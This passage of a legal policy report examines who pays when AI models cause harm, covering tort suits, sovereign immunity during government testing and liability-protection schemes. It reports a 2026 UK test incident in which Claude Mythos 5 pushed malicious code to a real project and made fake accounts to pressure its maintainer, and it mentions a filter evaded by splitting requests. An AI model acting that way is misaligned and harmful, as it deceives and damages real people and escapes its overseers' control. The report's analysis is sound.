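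The privilege keeps the protected evidence out of court, but a victim can still use other evidence to prove the same facts. If the developer had reproduced the weakness in its own unclassified tests, the victim could use those results. An outside expert could also test the released model. But a victim who needed the classified report to show that the developer knew of the danger might lose the case for lack of proof.

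Classification can also hurt the developer by keeping out evidence that would help its defence, such as proof that it spent a month fixing a secret weakness or that the model did well on the NSA's benchmark. If the developer cannot present a valid defence without state secrets, the judge may dismiss the whole case, which protects the company but leaves the victim without compensation. If the secret evidence would only have made the defence somewhat stronger, the trial may go on without it.

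### The administration's turn to liability

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration began to present lawsuits as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable", and he refused to give AI companies a liability shield. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), he called the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's servers the "responsibility of the OpenAI management".

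Sacks similarly thought that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and he wanted the Justice Department to step in if models got out of control. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning gives victims no new right to sue, but a company that hid an incident after being warned would look worse to a jury.

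The advantage of making developers pay for harm their models cause is that nobody has to predict which safeguards will be best. A developer that expects to pay can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, and it usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. But the policy works only if developers expect to pay, and several experts doubt that they would under current law.

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. The Houston professor Weil proposed three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about tort law and told the Senate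 hearing that it was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. But he too wanted Congress to act, and suggested letting victims sue developers under the hacking law and imposing strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, for serious injuries and deaths in AI cyber incidents.

A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, defends the use of tort law against catastrophic risk but concedes that existing law does not adequately deter very large harms. A company with $50 billion in assets has little more to lose from causing $500 billion of damage than from causing $50 billion, because either would bankrupt it. Victims also cannot sue until the damage has happened, which makes testing before release more valuable for the worst risks.

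The administration's policy is also in tension with its opposition to state AI laws, because liability in the United States comes mostly from state law. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The two positions are compatible if the federal government overrides only AI-specific rules and leaves ordinary tort law alone, but a broad federal override could remove the lawsuits that Bessent and Sacks are relying on.

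### An attack on a hospital

Suppose that in March the center's testers report that a new model, with its safeguards removed, took over a simulated hospital network in 40 of 50 attempts. The developer adds a filter that blocks 98% of attack requests in its own trials, then releases the model in April without asking the testers to try the finished version. In June a criminal gets past the filter by splitting an attack into dozens of harmless-looking requests, and shuts down a hospital for nine days. The criminal gets in through an old program for which a patch had been available for a year.

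The criminal is liable for all the harm and can go to prison, but will probably never pay damages, so the hospital sues the developer. The developer's terms of service may limit what its customers can claim, but the hospital never agreed to them.

The March report makes it very hard for the developer to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The developer's filter is good evidence that it took the warning seriously, and no filter can stop everything. The hospital's best argument is probably that the developer never had the filter retested, although splitting up requests was a known way to evade filters and another week of testing would have cost little compared with a hospital's closure. The developer would reply that a retest might have missed this too. If the developer's records show that the model wrote the code used in the attack, the hospital can prove that the model contributed, but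 the two sides would still argue over whether another model would have worked just as well.

If the developer improved its filter after the attack, the hospital could not use that improvement to prove carelessness, because courts do not want to discourage such improvements. This rule does not cover the April filter, which the developer added before the attack.

The hospital is also responsible for the old program, and most states reduce a plaintiff's award by its share of the fault. Suppose the hospital lost $12 million in revenue and spent $8 million on damaged computers and data, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the criminal, 25% to the developer and 15% to the hospital. The amount the developer owes then depends on whether state law allows claims for lost revenue and whether the developer has to cover the criminal's unpaid share.

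| Losses the court allows | Developer pays only its own share | Developer also covers the criminal's share |
|---|---|---|
| All $20 million | $5 million | $17 million |
| Only the $8 million for computers and data | $2 million | $6.8 million |

The developer could therefore owe from $2 million to $17 million for the same attack, even with the same jury. Punitive damages are unlikely because the developer tried to fix the problem, but they would have been a real risk if it had ignored the report.

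A patient who was harmed because the hospital had to turn ambulances away could sue the developer as well. The limit on financial losses would not bar the claim, but the patient would have to prove that faster treatment would have prevented the injury. The patient could also sue the hospital over its outdated program. An Alabama mother brought a similar claim, alleging that a ransomware attack in 2019 kept hospital staff from noticing that her baby was in distress during birth.

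The company that made the old program is in a fairly strong position because it had offered a fix, and its contract with the hospital probably limits its liability. A business that resold access to the model might be more exposed to liability if it had ignored signs that its customer was a criminal.

The government's testers had known since March how the model could harm a hospital. The hospital might want to sue the government for not warning it or not stopping the release, but suits against the government face special obstacles that do not protect the developer.

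## Liability for harm during government testing

The hospital would probably lose a suit against the government. Under a rule called sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and Congress has given only partial consent. The same rule limits claims over harm that happens while federal staff are running the model in a test.

Government testing can cause harm in three ways. The model might damage an outsider's systems, for example by breaking into a real company's network that it found on the internet. Hackers might steal the model's weights or the design of its safeguards from an agency, or an employee might sell them. The government might also cost the developer money by reporting a danger that the model does not pose, or by finishing the tests late.

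### When someone can sue the United States

Before 1946, people injured by a careless federal employee usually had to ask Congress for a private bill, a law compensating one person. The Federal Tort Claims Act let them sue the government instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, the plaintiff must show that a federal employee's negligent or wrongful act on the job caused injury or property damage. The act must also be one for which a private person would be liable under the law of the place where it happened. NIST has its headquarters in Maryland, so Maryland negligence law would probably govern a claim over a test there.

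The victim must first file a claim with the agency within two years and give it six months to respond. If the case reaches trial, a judge decides it without a jury. An older Congressional Research Service report, *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, notes that courts cannot award punitive damages against the government or hold it strictly liable. Large awards come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit, so one lawsuit would not use up the Commerce center's $10 million a year. The tester who made the mistake is generally not liable to the victim, even if the victim cannot recover from the government either.

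*FTCA Common Defenses* (2026), a guide from the legal nonprofit Democracy Forward, describes the government's usual defences. One is that no private person does anything comparable to what the agency did. This defence looks weak here, because private groups such as SecureBio also test models. The Supreme Court let a suit go ahead in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) over a Coast Guard lighthouse whose light had gone out, although few private people run lighthouses.

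The Act's exceptions, most of which are in the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions*, are a bigger obstacle. The broadest, the discretionary function exception, protects the government when an official makes a policy judgment, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so even a foolish decision can qualify. According to LSU's *Discretionary Acts*, the exception is meant to keep judges from using injury suits to second-guess social, economic and political decisions. Telling a policy judgment from ordinary carelessness is often hard. In a 1987 study for a federal advisory agency, *The Discretionary Function Exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act*, Cass called the exception "a continuing source of difficulty", and later Supreme Court decisions have only partly resolved that difficulty.

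The misrepresentation exception bars claims by people who relied on a false statement from the government, even if the official was merely careless. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple who had overpaid for a house because of a faulty federal appraisal could not recover damages. The exception would also bar a power company's claim if the center wrongly told it that a model was safe to use on its network. But in *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Court allowed a claim over careless federal supervision of a house's construction, because the harm came from poor work and not only from a false statement. If the center's staff damaged the power company's network while showing it how to use the model, the company could rely on that case.

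The government is also not liable for harm caused by independent contractors. To decide whether someone is a contractor or an employee, courts mainly look at whether the agency controlled how the person did the work day to day. Under the Act, anyone who acts for an agency in an official capacity counts as an employee, even if they are not on its payroll. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised staff to support government testing. If one of its engineers worked under the center's daily direction, a court might treat the engineer as a federal employee, and the United States would then be liable for the engineer's mistakes.

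Finally, the Act does not cover claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this excludes any injury suffered abroad, even if the careless decision was made in the United States. If a model reached the internet from a laboratory in Maryland and damaged a computer in Munich, the computer's owner would have no claim under the Act.

### Aircraft inspections and a polio vaccine

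Two Supreme Court cases from the 1980s show how the discretionary function exception might apply to testing. In 1973, a fire started in a lavatory waste bin on a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 approaching Paris, and more than 120 people died. The airline and the victims' families argued that federal officials should not have certified the aircraft type, because the bin did not meet fire-safety rules. The officials had checked only a sample of the manufacturer's work, and apparently nobody had looked at the bin.

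In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected the claims. It held that the decision to rely on spot checks was a policy judgment about how to use a limited staff. The discretionary function exception protected that decision, and it also protected the choices inspectors made in carrying out the policy, such as how far to trust a manufacturer and what to examine.

The Commerce center is in much the same position, because its small staff has to choose which models to test and which abilities to examine. *Varig* would therefore count against a hospital that blamed the center for missing a danger. The hospital's claim that officials knew of the danger and kept quiet is somewhat stronger, but courts often treat a decision about whether to warn the public as a policy judgment too, and here officials would have weighed the warning against the risk of helping attackers.

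In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), by contrast, the Court let the family's suit go ahead. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old in 1979 when he caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that the regulations required. The Court held unanimously that officials have no discretion when a statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribes what they must do. Where officials do have a choice, the exception covers only choices based on public policy.

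Three years later, in *United States v. Gaubert*, the Court added that the government keeps its protection when an employee obeys a specific rule, because the employee is carrying out the policy behind it. If a rule leaves room for choice, judges presume that the choice involves policy, and the plaintiff has to show otherwise. But the Court said the government would not be protected if an official caused an accident by driving carelessly on government business, because the constant judgment that driving takes has little to do with policy.

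### A tester and a containment rule

Suppose a NIST rule requires testers to disconnect every test machine from the internet before loading a reduced-safeguard version of a model. A tester follows the rule, but the model gets out through a maintenance connection that the rule's writers overlooked and wrecks a company's servers. The company would probably lose a suit against the government, because the tester obeyed the rule and deciding what the rule should cover looks like the kind of judgment that *Varig* protects.

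A second tester ignores the rule and leaves the connection on because that makes it easier to download tools. The rule left the tester no discretion, so under *Berkovitz* the discretionary function exception does not apply. The company still has to prove negligence and causation, but breaking a safety rule is good evidence of negligence.

This kind of argument can succeed against an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *North Dakota v. United States* (2024) describes a suit in which the state accused the Army Corps of Engineers of mishandling federal land during oil pipeline protests in 2016 and 2017. The judge found that the Corps had failed to follow its own mandatory permit process and, in April 2025, ordered the government to pay nearly $28 million.

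The outcome is much less certain if the rule tells testers only to take "appropriate" steps to isolate a model. A tester who left a model's internet access on after weighing the realism of the test against the danger probably made a policy judgment, but one who meant to turn it off and forgot made no such judgment and is more like the careless driver. In *Andrulonis v. United States* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld an award to a state laboratory worker who caught rabies during a vaccine experiment. A federal scientist knew about the dangerous conditions in the laboratory and did not warn him, and the court did not consider that failure a policy judgment.

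Executive Order 14409 would not help the company much, because its call for "appropriate" security requirements is too general to specify what a tester must do in a given situation. The company would need the detailed rules, which may be in the unpublished framework or a classified manual.

The law also gives agencies a bad incentive to write vague guidance instead of strict containment rules, because an agency with strict rules is easier to sue when someone breaks one. The effect may be small, since damages come from the Judgment Fund and officials have other reasons to avoid an accident, but government lawyers reviewing a draft rule will notice whether it says "must" or "should".

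### The developer's own claims

If testers left a description of a developer's safeguards on an unprotected server and a rival downloaded it, the developer's most direct claim would be for breach of contract. The Tucker Act lets companies bring such claims in the Court of Federal Claims. A developer with a CRADA could cite a 2008 case in which that court held that the Air Force had breached its CRADA with Spectrum Sciences by disclosing the company's confidential information about bomb-assembly equipment.

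A developer with only a memorandum of understanding may have no contract to enforce. Even if the memorandum includes a binding promise of confidentiality, the developer might not get damages for a breach. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a government employee's claim for damages over a breach of a confidentiality clause in a mediation agreement, because nothing in the agreement suggested that the government had agreed to pay for a breach. A developer's lawyers would therefore want the agreement to mention damages explicitly.

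Misuse of trade secrets is a separate claim and does not always need a contract. The federal statute on trade-secret theft does not let companies sue the United States, so the developer would have to rely on state law through the Federal Tort Claims Act. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the FDA had posted on its website details of how a company made its thyroid drug. An appeals court let the company's claim proceed because federal law forbade the disclosure and officials had no discretion to break it. The developer whose safeguards ended up on an open server could make a similar argument, but it would first have to show that it had given the information in confidence. A memorandum that does not mention confidentiality would make that harder.

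If foreign hackers stole the information from a well-guarded network, the claim would be weaker, because agencies have to balance security against cost and convenience. The developer would need to find a mandatory rule that the agency had broken. CISA's binding directives could provide one, since they order civilian agencies to fix certain known flaws by set dates. If NIST missed such a date and the hackers came in through that flaw, the developer could cite *Berkovitz*. The directives do not bind the NSA's classified systems. If an employee sold the secrets for private gain, a court would probably find that the employee had acted outside the scope of employment. The developer would then have a claim only against the employee, who is unlikely to be able to pay.

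The Constitution provides one more route, since it requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides, and it objected when the agency planned to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

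Whether there was a taking depended on when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably expect confidentiality, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Before 1972, the law contained no such guarantee. After 1978, it explicitly allowed the agency to use and disclose the data, and Monsanto submitted its data anyway to sell its products. The Court also held that the Trade Secrets Act did not itself guarantee companies confidentiality.

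A developer under an ordinary memorandum looks more like Monsanto before 1972 or after 1978, because it hands over its model voluntarily and no statute promises that the agency will keep the model confidential. The developer would have a much stronger claim if officials had promised confidentiality in writing and then deliberately given its safeguard design to a competitor. An accidental leak is usually not a taking, because the government did not intend to use the property.

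Claims over errors and delay are the weakest. If testers mix up two versions of a model and wrongly report a serious danger, a developer that postpones its release for a week could lose $70 million in sales, at the $10 million a day assumed earlier. Because that loss comes from relying on a false statement, the misrepresentation exception probably bars the claim. Another exception covers interference with contract rights, which makes it hard to sue over lost customers. A takings claim would be no stronger. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, even though the landowners, unlike the developer, had not agreed to wait.

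The White House order does not strengthen any of these claims. A clause in section 5 rules out enforceable rights, so a developer cannot sue under the order if the government keeps its model for 40 days instead of 30. The clause covers only rights that might come from the order itself, so developers keep any claims they have under a CRADA, the Federal Tort Claims Act or the Constitution.

### The British test of July 2026

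The best-documented example of a model causing trouble during a government test comes from Britain. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was comparing two practice networks. It had seven models search them for a protected piece of data, in 122 runs. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour.

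*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same day, 23 October 2026, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a tenth run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that also went out of bounds.

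The institute had deliberately given the model internet access to download tools, so the model did not break out of a sealed environment. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Anthropic noted that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

The institute had also made a mistake in some runs, where its instructions wrongly led the model to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reported Anthropic's view that this made an honest solution very difficult, if not impossible. But the institute found that the model had misbehaved in some runs even with the right instructions. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

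Both organisations also blamed the model. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had not reliably acted as its developer intended. The institute's researchers replayed the test in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

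In October the institute concluded that a test environment must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves. It had already promised to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that could block a model's actions during a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's first response, in which the company called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely.

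### If an American agency had run it

Suppose the Commerce center had run the same test, the maintainer had accepted the code, and a factory in Ohio that installed it had to replace $5 million of ruined equipment. The obvious defendants would be the United States and Anthropic.

The government would have a strong defence of its decision to allow internet access. The British institute wrote that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. An American court might well call that a policy judgment, even if a bad one. It might well take the same view of the lack of live monitoring, which an agency could present as a choice about how to spend a small budget.

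The factory would have a better claim over the faulty instructions, because a mistake in a prompt involves no policy decision. But it would have to prove that correct instructions would have prevented the attack, and the model's behaviour in the correctly configured runs suggests that they might not have. The factory's claim would be strongest if the testers had broken a written American rule against open internet access.

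The factory's position changes if a contractor built the environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests that one outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts that misconfiguration with the British institute's deliberate choice. If such a partner had been working for the center, the factory would probably have to sue the partner instead of the government. A contractor can sometimes share the government's immunity when it does what a lawful contract requires, but one that connected a supposedly closed network to the internet would struggle to argue that it had followed its contract.

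If Anthropic had run the test on its own computers while officials only supplied questions and watched, the factory's main claim would be an ordinary negligence claim against the company. The officials might still share the blame if they saw the model attack a real project and did nothing, though the government would argue they had no duty to step in.

Liability also depends on who removed the safeguards. If the center's staff switched off the filters, as the British institute did, the government could defend that as a policy judgment too, since testers cannot measure a model's full hacking skill with the filters on. If Anthropic had removed them before handing over the model, it could not rely on the exception for policy judgments, and a jury could judge its decision.

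Anthropic would still have a reasonable defence, because it gave the model to professional testers, who asked for a version without filters and were responsible for containing it. That defence would be much weaker if Anthropic had seen the model attack outsiders in its own tests and had not told the center. After the incidents of 2026, any developer would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen such behaviour.

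Government immunity can increase the amount a developer has to pay. Suppose a court would assign 60% of the fault for the $5 million loss to the center and 40% to Anthropic.

| Situation | Government pays | Developer pays | Factory bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory can sue both | $3 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| The government is immune, and the developer owes only its own share | Nothing | $2 million | $3 million |
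| The government is immune, and state law makes the developer cover the whole loss | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

A defendant that has paid more than its share can sometimes recover the difference from the United States, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Yellow Cab* (1951). But it normally cannot recover it when an exception would have barred the victim from suing the government. In the last row of the table, Anthropic would therefore pay $3 million for the center's mistakes. If the factory were in Canada, the foreign country exception would protect the government even if its testers had broken a written rule.

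Congress could still choose to pay. After a cargo of federal fertiliser exploded at Texas City in 1947 and killed more than 500 people, the Supreme Court held that the discretionary function exception barred the victims' claims. Congress passed a special law in 1955, eight years after the explosion, that paid them nearly $17 million. A developer that wants more certainty needs the government to promise payment before the test begins.

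## Liability protection in return for sharing models

No developer has announced that it has been promised liability protection in return for sharing a model. A developer that shares a new model reveals secrets to the government, may lose weeks of sales, and remains as liable as before for any harm the model causes after release. Sharing may even weaken the developer's position in court, because a written warning from testers is strong evidence against it.

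Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a law firm's note published two days after the June order was signed, suggested that participation might bring developers credibility, access to trusted deployment channels and closer alignment with the government's cybersecurity priorities. It did not list protection from lawsuits among the benefits. It also advised developers to check what the government could do with their information and how long it would have access to the model.

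None of the five developers with testing agreements appears to have publicly demanded legal protection as a condition of testing. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the draft's thresholds for blocking a model were more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those thresholds concern when the government could stop a release, not who would pay for any harm if it didn't.

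### Who pays for a $100 million loss

Suppose a court would find that a developer's carelessness cost a chain of hospitals $100 million. How much the developer has to pay would depend on what kind of liability protection it has.

Immunity bars the claim, so the hospitals bear the whole loss. A cap on damages lets them sue but limits what they can collect, here to $20 million. If the government indemnifies the developer, the hospitals can still sue for the full loss, and taxpayers pay what the developer owes.

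A safe harbour protects only a developer that has met stated conditions, such as submitting its model for testing. The protection can be immunity, a cap on liability, or just a presumption that the developer was careful. The table assumes immunity.

Insurance is a contract that the developer buys. In the table, the developer pays the first $10 million of the loss, the insurer pays the next $60 million, and the developer pays the rest.

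| Protection | Developer pays | Hospitals bear | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Immunity | Nothing | $100 million | Nothing |
| Cap of $20 million | $20 million | $80 million | Nothing |
| Full federal indemnity | Nothing | Nothing | Taxpayers: $100 million |
| Safe harbour, conditions met | Nothing | $100 million | Nothing |
| Safe harbour, a condition missed | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
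| Insurance | $40 million | Nothing | Insurer: $60 million |

The hospitals would much prefer an indemnity to immunity, but both have the same effect on the developer's finances and so weaken its incentive to be careful. Insurance weakens that incentive less, because the developer still pays part of the loss and an insurer can charge a careless developer more.

### Why an agency cannot simply promise to pay

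The Commerce center could not offer the developer a full indemnity on its own authority. In the 1960s the government bought the herbicide Agent Orange from several chemical companies for use in Vietnam. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued the companies, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. One of them, Hercules, paid nearly $19 million of that and asked the government to reimburse it.

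In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the company had no written indemnity from the government, and the Supreme Court refused to infer one from the circumstances. One reason was that an open-ended promise to repay the company would normally have broken the Antideficiency Act, because Congress had not set aside the money. The Court therefore thought it unlikely that a contracting officer had meant to make such a promise.

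The same problem would arise if the center promised to cover "any loss" from a test. A $100 million loss would be ten times its yearly allocation. The center could probably promise to pay up to $500,000 if it had authority to spend money that way and set the full amount aside. That might pay to replace some damaged servers, but it would not reassure a developer worried about harm to a hospital. Some federal laboratories' standard CRADAs require the company to cover the government's losses.

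Hercules also relied on a clause in the Defense Production Act that protects companies from damages for complying with orders under the Act. The Court read the clause as a defence against claims, with no promise of repayment if the defence failed. If a president used the Act to compel a developer to hand over a model, the developer could try to use that defence against claims for harm during the test, but a developer that volunteered its model could not.

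### Indemnity for unusually hazardous work

Congress can authorise the kind of promise that the Antideficiency Act otherwise forbids. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president allow certain agencies to make exceptional contracts that help national defence. Under the executive order that implements the law, those agencies, which include the Defense and Commerce departments, can indemnify a contractor against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks without a dollar limit.

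The contract must define the risk, and a very senior official must approve the indemnity. It covers losses beyond the contractor's insurance, but not those caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's top managers. In 1998 the Army used the law to indemnify the maker of its anthrax vaccine.

This would fit a classified NSA test of a reduced-safeguard version fairly well. The contract could define the hazard as the model escaping from the test network and damaging other computers. In the earlier example of a wrecked factory in Ohio, the developer might have to pay for the center's mistakes as well as its own. Under such a contract, the factory would still be compensated, but taxpayers would pay the developer's share too.

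To receive indemnity, a developer with only a memorandum of understanding would first need a contract. Officials would also have to decide that testing a language model is unusually hazardous, which might be easier after the incidents of 2026. The indemnity would cover risks from the contract work, so it would not protect the developer if a criminal misused the commercial version months later.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

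The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. For example, suppose a developer tells the government that a customer is using its model to attack banks, and includes the customer's internet addresses and methods. If the developer follows the Act's rules, the customer cannot sue it for sharing this information. The Act also protects companies from liability, including antitrust claims, when they share such information with each other.

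The Act protects against liability for reporting a danger but doesn't change liability for the danger itself. A bank that lost money in the attack could therefore still sue the developer for selling a model with weak safeguards.

The Act would fit AI testing only in part. It covers information about ways of defeating a security control, which might include a description of a jailbreak. Giving the center access to a model probably would not qualify, because the model is a product and does not describe a threat. The protection for sharing with the government also generally applies only to information sent through a Homeland Security channel, and the center is at NIST.

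Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share cyber threat information, thinks the law's existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the law would benefit from an update to include, for example, distillation attacks by rivals.

The Act was still in force in early December 2026. It first lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through temporary spending laws, with further lapses. It was next due to expire on 11 December, and banks, utilities and other industries wanted it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 8 December House leaders introduced a spending bill that would fund the government to 19 March and also extend the Act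 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending*).

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may end the stalemate, but developers deciding now what to share cannot count on that.

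The White House has tried to encourage reporting without Congress. A memo dated 7 December gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report cyber incidents they have no duty to disclose, and to propose ways of easing the liability that may result, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. Companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they reported. An agency can often decide not to penalise a company that comes forward, but a presidential memo cannot remove a hospital's right to sue under state law. The memo also concerns incidents, so it offers little to a developer that shares a model before anything has gone wrong.

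### The SAFETY Act of 2002

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some companies hesitated to sell security products because lawsuits could bankrupt them if a product failed during a terrorist attack. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act, which lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism technology and limit the seller's liability.

The first level of approval, designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. If that were $30 million and an attack caused $100 million of damage, the victims could collect at most $30 million from the seller. Designation also rules out punitive damages. The second level, certification, gives the seller a presumption that the government contractor defence applies. A victim can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in giving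 the department information.

The law is a closer precedent for AI testing than the others in one respect, because the seller gets protection by giving the government evidence about its product. It provides a temporary designation for technology that is still being tested. It also covers software, and in 2015 the department certified products from the cybersecurity company FireEye.

But the technology must be made or obtained for the specific purpose of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. That would make it hard for a general-purpose model that also writes essays and tax advice to qualify, though a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons would have a much better chance. The department looks at whether a product works, so doing well on hacking tests would not be enough for a model to qualify.

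The protection also applies only if the secretary of homeland security determines that an act of terrorism took place. The definition does not require a political motive, so an attack on hospitals for ransom might count. The department appears never to have made this determination. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor had a certified service. MGM and its insurers later settled with the victims for $800 million, and no court ruled on the argument.

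### Shared insurance for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents but requires reactor owners to make a large sum available to victims. Each large power reactor has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider further help for victims.

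In exchange for the cap, owners give up some defences after a serious accident, including the argument that they were careful. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because it gave victims a more certain source of payment than an ordinary lawsuit against one company would have.

An AI version could require each frontier developer to insure itself and contribute after a disaster at any of them, which would give developers a financial reason to care about one another's safety. With so few companies, the contributions would have to be much larger. Five developers paying $166 million each would raise only $830 million, and each would have to pay about $3.2 billion to reach $16 billion. A developer of open-weight models might be unable to pay its share, and a foreign one might refuse.

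Nuclear plant owners must carry insurance as a condition of their operating licence, and they get no liability protection just for letting inspectors in. Voluntary AI testing involves no such licence, so Congress would have to either require developers to join an insurance pool or offer a liability cap generous enough to attract them.

### Proposals in Congress and the states

No federal law gives developers liability protection for having a frontier model tested. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of AI bills by the law firm Steptoe, listed only one as enacted by 3 August, and that law concerns sexually exploitative images.

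The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would create a conditional safe harbour. Under the text on Congress.wiki, a developer would be immune from civil liability for certain errors by its AI product. To qualify, it would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes matters such as the product's training data, test methods and limitations. PYMNTS reported that the protection would apply only when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, used the product. A hospital attacked by a criminal who used a chatbot could therefore still sue the developer. The bill rewards disclosure but does not require a government test, and the developer would write the model card itself.

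Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an antitrust exemption instead. Competing developers could exchange information, software or staff to deal with serious AI security risks. They could also agree to delay a release if they first notified the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. A company sued under the antitrust laws would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for those purposes. The exemption would not cover price-fixing, and the amendment would keep the notices from the public.

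Latta's proposal dates from June 2026 and does not appear to have become law. It would help two developers that wanted to compare jailbreaks, or to agree that neither would release a dangerous model first. It would not affect negligence claims. It covers exchanges between organisations outside the federal government, so it would not protect a developer that shared its model only with the center.

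A much broader bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would protect developers from suits over "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety and transparency, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI backed the bill, which was still pending in April 2026.

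Under the threshold, a developer whose carelessness contributed to 90 serious injuries could face ordinary lawsuits, while one whose carelessness contributed to 110 might owe nothing. This is backwards for the public, because developers most need a reason to prevent the worst harms, though it may make sense to a company that could survive the smaller case but not the larger one.

Under SB 3444, a developer's published safety protocol would have to describe its tests for foreseeable critical harms and what the developer would do if a model crossed a risk threshold, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The law would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

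California's SB 813 came closest to offering developers legal protection in return for outside testing. An early version would have given a developer a defence against injury and property claims if a licensed private body had certified its model. The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom, the nonprofit behind the bill, planned to try again in California and other states in 2026 with a different kind of protection. The presumption of compliance in S. 5051, the consumer AI bill, is a weaker version of the same idea.

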